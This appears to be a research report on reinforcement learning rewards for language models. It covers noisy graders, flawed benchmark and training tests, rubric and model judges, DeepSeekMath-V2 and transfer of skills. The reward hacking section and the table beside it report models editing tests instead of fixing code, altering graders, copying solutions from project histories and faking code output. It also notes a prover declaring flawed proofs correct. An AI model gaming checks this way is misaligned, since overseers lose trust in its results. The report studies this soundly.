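A developer who knows a grader's error rates can correct for random errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests a rule that replaces each reward R with (R − f)/(1 − f − n), where f is the share of wrong answers the grader accepts and n is the share of right answers it rejects. If f is 10% and n is 20%, a reward of 1 becomes about 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes about −0.14. Right answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers earn 0, as they would with a perfect grader. Models trained this way did nearly as well on six mathematics tests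 as models trained on error-free rewards.

The correction can't remove a mistake that the grader always accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of this sort in an otherwise perfect grader, then used it to train small models to add and subtract decimal numbers:

| Planted error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in one common format | Slower learning, but a similar final accuracy |
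| Accepts answers that are close to the right one | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any attempt containing the word "Certainly" | Accuracy levels off too low |
| Accepts any attempt containing the word "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

When the grader rejected a format, the models learned to avoid it and then improved as usual. When it accepted near misses, almost every attempt soon earned the reward, which left the models nothing to learn from. When it rewarded the word "Certainly", the models mostly added the word to reasoning that was otherwise sound. When it rewarded "python", they learned to write something that looked like code and invent its output, so they lost the ability to do the sums.

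Accuracy could collapse even if the grader accepted very few wrong answers at first, because training made those answers more common. A low error rate before training is therefore weak evidence that a grader is safe to use.

Ordinary weak tests can be less harmful than these planted errors. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, one with the original tests (about three per task) and the other with about 105 tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the programs that passed them but failed the larger set were actually wrong. Yet the two versions' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 points.

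The wrong programs were varied and did not become more common during training, so the model doesn't seem to have learned a trick it could repeat. A larger model might learn one, and Zhang's claims cover only small models and short training runs.

### Faulty tests in real software tasks

The best-known evidence about real tests comes from *benchmarks*, which are sets of tasks for measuring models, not training them. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from real Python projects. The model gets a description of a fault and has to fix the code, and hidden tests from the original repair are used to check the result. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024.

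OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a later audit of 138 of these tasks, which OpenAI picked because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently in 64 tries. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One set of tests used a function called "get_annotation", though the task description never mentioned that name.
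- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra behaviour. One task described a single fault, but its tests also checked the repairs of two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark if all the others are sound.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and researchers found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Other tasks had tests that were too lenient, which the engineers chose as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

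These figures matter for training because developers build many training tasks in the same way. They typically accept a task if the original repair passes the tests and the faulty code fails them. This check shows that a model can earn the reward, but not that every correct repair would earn it.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a training collection of this kind. Two AI systems looked for tests that might reject a correct repair, then wrote alternative repairs and ran the tests on them. They found such tests in 55% of 2,001 tasks. Two of the researchers independently checked 45 of the suspect test conditions, and both agreed with the AI systems about 33.

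Flaws were most common among the tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of the collection, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved were flawed, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. For one task, adding a sentence stating the missing requirement raised the model's successes from none in eight attempts to seven. The supply of very hard software problems is therefore smaller than it looks, because some tasks that seem very hard are flawed.

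The researchers then trained the model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited ones of similar difficulty. Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-bench Pro than training on the originals. Only dropping the tasks that the model never solved produced no such gain, because those tasks had given it almost no signal. The flawed tasks that it sometimes solved were probably more harmful, since they rewarded repairs that happened to match unstated details.

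The tests in SWE-Gym also accepted many wrong repairs. Even on the audited tasks, at least 26% of the distinct repairs that passed were wrong. The team added tests that caught about a quarter of these wrong repairs, but this made no detectable difference to the trained model. That is consistent with the MBPP experiment, though the three-quarters that the added tests missed could still have had an effect.

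*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined successful attempts that developers had already used to fine-tune coding models. A reviewing model judged 6.9% of 873 attempts whose repair differed from the reference to be wrong, and the rate in a second collection was 5.4%. These rates are lower partly because Rajan counted only mistakes on cases that the task description covers.

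### When a model exploits the check

*Reward hacking* is easiest to see in robots and simulations. Patel and AJ describe a robot arm that was meant to learn to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it learned to turn the block upside down instead. In another case, a simulated walker found a glitch that let it move without taking a step.

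Language models do similar things. An outside evaluator found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a task's tests instead of fixing the code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Measurements from 2026 show that hacking can take over a training run, but that it depends heavily on the model and the task. Gupta and Joshi describe these results:

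| Setting | How often models hacked |
|---|---|
| Training with tests that the model could alter | Two of eight models learned to do so, and hacking peaked at 80–90% of attempts |
| Training on programming problems with a grader that the model could alter | One model hacked in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems |
| Logic puzzles with a checker that looked only at the answers, not the rule behind them | Models trained by RL took a shortcut, one of them on up to 74% of hard puzzles |
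| Tests of 13 frontier models on tasks with software tools | 0% to 22.3%, depending on the model |

The first two experiments deliberately left a loophole open, so they show how far a trick can spread once a model finds it, but not how common hacking is in a laboratory's ordinary training. In the experiment with the 99.9% rate, hacking took hold most easily when the model rarely earned rewards honestly, so hard problems are again the most vulnerable to hacking.

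Models can also learn reward hacking from examples. When researchers fine-tuned six models on worked attempts, only 1.2% of which contained hacking, two began to hack within 100 steps of RL.

### What a sound task costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". A founder of a company that builds environments said that checking a grader for loopholes takes many rounds of revision.

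Buyers pay partly for this work. Interviewees put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare cases at $20,000. A faulty task also wastes the computing power the laboratory uses on it, which the company Mechanize estimates at about $2,400 per task.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a laboratory buys tasks at $500 each and spends another $2,400 per task on computing power. If 30% of the tasks are broken, as in SWE-bench Pro, the total of $2,900 per task comes to about $4,140 per sound task. The laboratory could therefore pay up to about $1,740, more than three times the original price, for a task that was certain to be sound. This assumes that broken tasks only waste the money spent on them. If they also teach the model to exploit graders, the laboratory should be willing to pay even more.

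Repairs can take much less work than this. Rajan reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours of engineers' time repairing or withdrawing 480 of its 731 tasks, which is about 50 minutes for each of the 480. In the tests on software tools, tighter graders cut the rate of hacking from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks.

Tests written by a model also need checking. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block wrong repairs, 62% of the new tests also rejected the reference repair. Running each new test on both the reference and the wrong repair identifies these faulty tests, and in one collection this method led to working tests for 290 of 324 known wrong repairs. But it requires a correct repair, which isn't available for unsolved tasks.

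## Rewards when no automatic check exists

A program can compare numbers, run tests and verify formal proofs, but it can't tell whether an essay is good or whether a lawyer chose the best argument. To train a model on tasks like these, developers have to get scores from people, from another model or from what eventually happens in the world.

### Checking and doing

Solving a Sudoku takes much longer than checking a finished one. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), drew a general principle from such differences while he was a researcher at OpenAI: the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. An ideal task meets five conditions:

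- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The score closely follows the quality of the solution.
- The score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Whether a task is easier to check than to do is only a rough guide to whether a model can be trained on it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers by hand takes about as long as adding them, but a computer does either instantly, so a developer could easily train a model on such sums. Training requires a check that is fast and reliable regardless of how hard the task is, as the five conditions describe.

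Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to check. But he also says that it is hard for a benchmark to become popular without an easy check. His evidence therefore includes few hard-to-check tasks and can't show how well AI would have done on them.

The conditions separate four tasks that programs can't grade:

| Task | Do experts agree on what is good? | Time for one check | Why the score may mislead |
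|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in ordinary language | Almost always | Hours to months | Readers miss subtle gaps |
| Essay | Only partly | Minutes to read, much longer to check the facts | Readers have different tastes |
| Business plan | Yes, if the aim is profit | Years | Luck and competitors affect the result |
| Legal case | Yes, if the aim is to win | Months or years | The judge and the opponent affect the result |

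The proof comes closest to Wei's ideal, because the main obstacle is the time an expert needs to read it. The essay fails the first condition, and Wei points out that checking all its facts may take longer than writing it. The business plan and the legal case have clear outcomes, but they arrive far too late to use in ordinary training.

Human graders are too slow to score every training attempt, even when the task is writing an essay. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts. If each were an essay that took ten minutes to read, one person would need more than 400 working years to read them all.

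### Rubrics, trained judges and self-checks

Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing materials beforehand, such as an answer key for a contest problem. For tasks without a single right answer, an expert can write a rubric that a language model can apply to every attempt.

Suppose the task is to write a legal brief, and a lawyer lists four criteria. A brief earns 4 points for citing the governing statute, 3 for answering the opponent's best argument, 2 for applying the law to the facts, and 1 for keeping to the page limit. The reward is the points earned divided by the 10 available. A brief that fails only to answer the opponent's argument scores 0.7, and one that only runs over the limit scores 0.9. The usual update can then favour the second brief, even though neither is perfect.

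The scores are only as good as the criteria and the model that applies them. A legal brief might answer the opponent's argument with an invented precedent, and a grading model that doesn't recognise the invention would award the points. Repeatable errors do more damage than random ones, because if the grading model makes this mistake every time, RL will encourage invented precedents.

A trained judge learns from examples instead of a list. Experts score a sample of attempts, and the developer trains a model to predict the scores they would give new ones. The judge's accuracy can fall during RL even if the judge doesn't change, because the model being trained starts to write things unlike the judge's examples.

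High scores also tend to include errors in the attempt's favour. Suppose a judge's score is an essay's true quality plus an independent error, both follow a bell curve, and the errors vary as much as the quality does. An essay that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. If the judge slightly overrates long essays, a model may be able to raise its score more easily by adding paragraphs than by improving its argument, and further training would then widen the gap between score and quality.

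A model can also grade its own work, which saves building a separate judge, but it may simply approve whatever it wrote.

### Two graders and a prover

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) combined a rubric, trained judges and self-checks in one system for proofs in ordinary language. DeepSeek had left such proofs out of R1's training.

The team collected 17,503 contest problems that call for proofs and had a model write candidate proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample using a short rubric: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with sound logic but small errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. A language model, the grader, then learned by RL to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score. Its reward was:

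R = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the grader's. If the grader gives 0.5 to a proof the mathematicians scored 0, it gets a reward of 0.5. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of 0.

A grader can get this reward by correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if it lists faults that don't exist. To fix this, mathematicians scored the quality of the grader's fault lists, and the team trained a second grader to predict those scores. They then multiplied the first grader's original reward by the second grader's score, so that listing false faults would lower the reward.

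On proofs not used in training, the average mark for the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the first grader predicted scores as accurately as before. The real improvement may have been smaller, because the second grader awarded these marks and its feedback had also been used to train the first grader.

The team next trained a prover, using the first grader's score as its reward. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, the prover tended to declare the proof correct even if the grader could easily find flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well:

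R = 0.76s + 0.24q(1 − |s′ − s|)

Now s is the grader's score for the proof, s′ is the prover's score for its own proof, and q is the mark for the quality of the self-assessment. If q is 1, the rewards are:

| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The prover always gets a higher reward for admitting a failure than for hiding it, and a much higher reward for a good proof. It therefore does best by finding and fixing its mistakes before it submits the proof.

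However, the formula rewards the prover for agreeing with the grader, which is the same as rewarding honesty only when the grader is right. Suppose the grader misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1. A prover that also misses the flaw earns 1.00, while one that detects it and scores itself 0 earns 0.76. Training could therefore teach the prover to miss the same flaws as the grader.

As the prover improved, its mistakes became subtler and took mathematicians longer to find. The team gradually automated the scoring of new proofs:

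1. The grader analyses each proof many times.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a fault, the second grader checks several times whether the fault is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real fault, it gets 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to mathematicians.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

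Repeated checking works well if the grader has some chance of detecting a mistake. If one analysis finds a particular flaw 10% of the time, 64 independent analyses will all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But if the grader can't identify why a step is wrong, 64 analyses may be no better than one.

For hard contest problems, Shao and colleagues combined the trained prover with a large search. It started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each. It then revised the 64 best proofs, using eight analyses for each, and repeated this up to 16 times or until a proof passed all 64 checks. A single problem could thus require more than 8,000 revised proofs. Mathematicians graded the final ones:

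| Contest | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The prover scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. It also did better than GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but its own grader decided which of those proofs were right. The contest results are stronger evidence because people outside the training loop judged the proofs.

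They show that informal grading can support training to a very high level in contest mathematics. But proofs suit the method unusually well, because mathematicians generally agree on whether a reported gap is real, which gives the second grader something definite to learn. When two critics disagree about whether an essay is moving, there may be no fact that settles it.

### From Olympiad proofs to research

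At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 with proofs written in ordinary language, according to Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 83.3% on the same problems, which is also 35 points. OpenAI has not explained how it rewarded its model. A statement quoted on Willison's weblog credits "recently developed techniques" without describing them.

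Experts can grade six contest proofs fairly quickly, but research proofs are harder to grade. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research-level problems from the First Proof challenge. OpenAI warns in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness on such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model and far more than experts could quickly review. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%.

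About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean. The others depend on informal checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and acknowledges that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification.

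Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired 14 others. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, which is a poor estimate of the error rate because nobody could have checked every manuscript so quickly. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

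Poor writing makes human checking even slower. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

Lean removes most doubts about the logic of a proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem. Leech and colleagues noted four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed this match for the formalized results. Some statements are much easier to check than others. The formal statement of one major result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function takes only nine lines and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a mistake.

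Two other OpenAI results show what can go wrong:

- **Navier–Stokes.** In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks that the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs.
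- **Yang–Mills.** In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory behind much of particle physics exists in a strict mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a critical blog post, argues that the Lean code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly excludes.

People reading a proof informally can also find things that Lean doesn't cover. A November manuscript on multiplying matrices contained a result about logic circuits that computer scientists had sought since the 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced this result, but two outside researchers noticed it while reading. The Lean proof covers only part of the matrix result, and Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that the circuit result still needs independent verification.

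Writing proofs in Lean might eventually make informal grading unnecessary in mathematics, but the work required varies widely. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that needed 1.2 million lines of Lean to formalize, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet formalized. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI says its model spent about 88 hours on the solution and 17 on formalization and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. If formalizing a proof routinely comes to take less work than discovering it, developers will be able to reward many research proofs automatically.

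OpenAI may already do so. Its announcement covers the computing power and the number of problems attempted, but not how the model was trained or rewarded. The rewards could have come from Lean, model judges, final answers or a mixture. The 722 manuscripts are therefore evidence of how far AI mathematics has come, but not that informal grading caused that progress. DeepSeekMath-V2 is better evidence on that question, because its developers published the reward.

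### Outcomes that arrive late or only once

A business or a lawsuit eventually produces a result that no one has to grade. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that such a result is not enough for training. He says a task must also be "grindable", meaning that a model can attempt it many times in parallel from the same starting state. This report calls such a task *replayable*.

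His main example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and ordinary software. Success is often easy to check, such as whether the right item was ordered, yet progress has been slower than in coding. For a coding task, a developer can give 1,000 agents identical copies of a project and let them work at once. Sending 1,000 agents through Amazon's checkout would soon get them blocked. Developers can build copies of popular websites instead, but this takes a lot of labour.

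Dwarkesh accepts that other causes also slow progress in computer use. Good visual data is scarcer in pre-training, and video fills up the context window. The slow progress therefore fits his argument but doesn't prove that a lack of replayability is the cause. He also expects the problem to ease once AI can build accurate copies of software by itself.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had listed similar requirements in November 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). An environment has to be resettable so that a new attempt can start, efficient so that many attempts are possible, and able to give a reward.

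The group comparison used to train R1 shows why replay matters. A single attempt has no others to be compared with, so its advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. Older methods avoid this by predicting the reward with a second network, but that network needs many comparable cases to learn from.

Chance also makes it hard to tell which strategy is better. Suppose one business strategy succeeds 12% of the time and another 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, you would need about 3,800 businesses using each strategy. A simulator could run that many overnight, but real businesses would each take years, and the market would change in the meantime.

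Dwarkesh applies the argument to winning court cases, trading at a profit and running election campaigns. Nobody can rerun an election 1,000 times with one speech changed to see whether the speech mattered. He says people still learn from such experiences because they need far fewer examples than models do. He estimates that models need a million times as many during training, though this figure is best read as a rough impression.

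A developer can replace the real event with an imitation, such as a mock trial in which another model plays the judge. This makes the task fast and repeatable, but the reward again comes from a model judge, and the trained model might learn arguments that win in the mock trial but fail in a real court.

### Whether skills carry over

Dwarkesh also describes the laboratories' reply to this argument. They are betting that practice on millions of checkable tasks will teach general skills, such as making plans and recovering from mistakes over weeks of work. A model with those skills could learn about an unfamiliar business on the job, by reading and trying things, without further changes to its weights, so it would not need a simulator for running a company.

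Dwarkesh calls this an open empirical question. In favour of the bet, he says models have become able to do longer and more ambitious tasks as RL has grown. Against it, he cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a model trained on short contexts may do worse when it works with long ones. Dwarkesh admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and it concerns the length of text a model handles more than the kind of work it does.

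Results on transfer are mixed. When Xu and colleagues trained a small base model only on mathematics problems, its score on MMLU-Pro, which tests many academic subjects, rose by more than 17 points. Part of this gain may come from the model simply learning to answer test questions in the required format, which base models have had little practice doing.

Other results are less encouraging. Training on mathematics barely improved Tan and colleagues' models on code and science, and R1's instruction-following score hardly changed after its first round of RL on reasoning problems.

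These studies don't contradict each other, because their models differ in size and in what they already knew. Together they suggest that practice transfers best to problems that benefit from the same careful working, and much less to tasks with different demands. Most of the models were small. A frontier model trained on thousands of kinds of task might generalise much better, but public experiments at that scale are lacking.

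All of these tests also have answers that a program can check. MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, and the test of following instructions uses fixed rules. The tests therefore measure transfer from one checkable field to another, while the laboratories are betting on transfer to fields like business strategy and legal argument, where no automatic check exists.

Researchers could test that bet more directly by asking experts to compare a model's work from before and after a round of training on mathematics and code, without telling them which was which. Measuring transfer takes far fewer human grades than training does. At ten minutes an essay, grading 500 essays from each version would take about 170 hours.

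## Whether reward training adds ability or makes existing ability reliable

Whether practice on checkable tasks carries over to other work depends partly on what the practice changes in the model. RL may teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, or it may only make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In the second case, the base model limits what RL can achieve. Training on more problems would bring the model closer to that limit, but raising the limit would take better pre-training or outside help.

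### One attempt and many attempts

A model's *pass@1* is its average success rate with a single attempt at each problem. Its *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, again averaged over the problems. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a test has ten problems. Before training, a model solves five of them on 40% of attempts and the other five on 2%. RL raises the pass rate on the easier five to 90% but lowers the rate on the harder five to 0.1%.

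| Attempts per problem (k) | Pass@k before training | Pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 45% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model does more than twice as well as the untrained one with one attempt, but solves far fewer problems with 256 attempts because it has almost stopped solving the five harder ones.

### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. The team, led from Tsinghua University, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. For mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. For programming and problems with pictures, RL started from models that had already been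 fine-tuned.

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt or a few. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every mathematics test. With 128 attempts at each problem in Minerva, a set of technical questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version. The results for code and pictures followed the same trend. Yue and colleagues also ran RL themselves on 2,000 mathematics problems. The share of those problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell as training went on.

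A base model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 such grade-school problems, and 24 of them had at least one sound chain of thought. On AIME 2024, five of the six clear cases had one. Six is a small sample, but guessing can't explain the programming results, since a random program has almost no chance of passing every test.

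Two further checks supported the same conclusion. The base model could solve nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers to two problems, and found that those answers were among the ones the base model already tended to produce.

With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did better than its base model at every k tested. A network of that size can therefore learn to solve more problems than its base model does, but RL training had not produced this improvement.

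### Why training can narrow what a model solves

An update on one problem changes weights that the model also uses for every other problem. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe this side effect with an approximation that holds for small updates:

change in log-probability of y′ ≈ η × K × A

Here y is the attempt used in the update, A is its advantage, η sets the size of the update, and y′ is an attempt at a different problem. K measures how far the weight changes that make y more likely also make y′ more likely. If y is wrong, A is negative. If K is also positive, because the model produces the two attempts in similar ways, penalising y makes y′ less likely too, even if y′ is right. Nguyen and colleagues call this loss *negative interference*.

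One study trained small Qwen and Llama models on the DeepScaleR problems. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@256, averaged over four mathematics tests, fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. The trained model also became less likely to produce correct solutions that the base model had found. Across pairs of checkpoints, more interference was associated with a larger fall in pass@k.

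Interference hurts performance most on problems the model rarely solves. The model keeps earning rewards on problems it often solves, and these rewards offset any loss. A problem with a 1% pass rate seldom produces a useful group, so when training on other problems lowers that rate, little pushes it back up, and useful groups become even rarer. Nguyen and colleagues call this outcome *winner-take-all*.

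Their remedy is to train only on problems with a low chance of success and to penalise the loss of earlier behaviour. With this method, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@k rose throughout training. The narrowing therefore depends at least partly on which problems the developer chooses. *BroRL* (2025) proposes making many more attempts per problem, arguing that this weakens a harmful effect of each update on answers the model didn't sample. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

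### Longer training on more varied tasks

The main opposing result comes from ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that earlier experiments covered too few subjects and stopped before the models had explored enough. They say RL can find solutions that are new to the model when the tasks are unfamiliar and training runs long enough.

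*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an Nvidia report on the same series of models, describes training that started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and used about 136,000 tasks in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Eight successive runs took about 16,000 GPU hours. A penalty kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself, and the developers periodically replaced that copy with a recent one so that the model could keep changing. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in code and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

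Pass@1 alone can't show whether the model solved anything new. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a team that includes Nvidia researchers, tested ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. At the largest number of attempts shown, the first version still outperformed its starting model on three kinds of puzzle: finding the rule that changes a row of numbers, planning how to move boxes, and colouring a network of 20 points so that no two linked points match.

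These were exceptions. On nine other kinds of puzzle, the starting model eventually caught up, and on three more it overtook ProRL:

| Task | Attempts | Starting model | ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard network colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Hard network colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
| Counting animals' legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 8,192 | 93.3% | 83.3% |

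The AIME row deserves little weight, because 8,192 random guesses would almost certainly include the right number. The count over all 3,404 questions in the comparison is more useful: ProRL's second version solved 48 that the starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. If these differences were only luck in sampling, gains and losses should be about equal, so most of the losses are probably real. The starting model may still have solved some of those 175 questions by lucky guesses.

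Of the 48 new successes, 39 were outside mathematics. This fits the argument in ProRL that RL can uncover more in areas that pre-training covered less.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also fail an attempt because it reaches the token limit before giving an answer. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, preprint, October 2026) measures how much of the gain in pass@1 comes from avoiding such failures. Yang compared 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with their starting models, all of which already wrote long chains of thought. Each model made eight attempts at every physics and mathematics problem, under several token limits.

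Yang splits each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- *Finishing* is the gain from answering within the limit more often.
- *Reliability* is the gain from being right more often in finished attempts.
- *Reach* is the trained model's score on problems where the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the starting model's score in the reverse case.

The calculation of reach includes a subtraction to account for chance. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about 43% of the time, so some problems that seem newly solvable after training are ones the starting model could already solve but missed through bad luck.

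On the remaining problems, the other two parts are:

finishing = (f₁ − f₀) × c₁

reliability = f₀ × (c₁ − c₀)

Here f is the share of attempts that finish, c is the share of finished attempts that are correct, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after RL. Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts before training and 90% afterwards, while its accuracy on finished attempts rises from 70% to 75%. Its pass@1 rises from 42% to 67.5%. Of that 25.5-point gain, 22.5 points come from finishing more attempts and 3 from higher accuracy on finished attempts.

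In the real models, changes in how often they finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in score under limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens. Extra tokens often helped the starting models as much as RL had. Yang selected the problems where RL had raised both the finishing rate and the score at the 4,000-token limit. On these problems, the trained models scored 68% at that limit, while the starting models scored 44% at the same limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens.

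For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model already finished at least 93% of its physics attempts within the token limit used in training. All 16 became more reliable at physics, by about 3 points on average, although physics made up little of their known training data. This is modest evidence of transfer between subjects.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. In most cases, the starting model succeeded when given more attempts, the result didn't replicate, or the answers differed only in form. Five held up as real gains in physics, two of them from ProRL's second version.

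Yang then tried to supply the missing knowledge during RL by providing each problem's *physical setup*, the principle that applies and the quantities that matter, which a model must identify before doing any algebra. Yang trained an 8-billion-parameter model for up to 60 updates and tested it on 87 hard problems kept out of training. Ordinary RL raised its score on these problems from 16% to 26%.

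| How Yang supplied the setup | Score on new problems compared with ordinary RL |
|---|---|
| A hint in the prompt | 1 point higher, within the margin of error |
| A teacher's full derivation | 5 points lower |
| Training the model to write out the setup | 3 points lower |
| Fine-tuning the model to begin with questions about the setup | No improvement over the untrained model |
| A reward for a right setup | Not measurable, because the model learned to exploit the grader |

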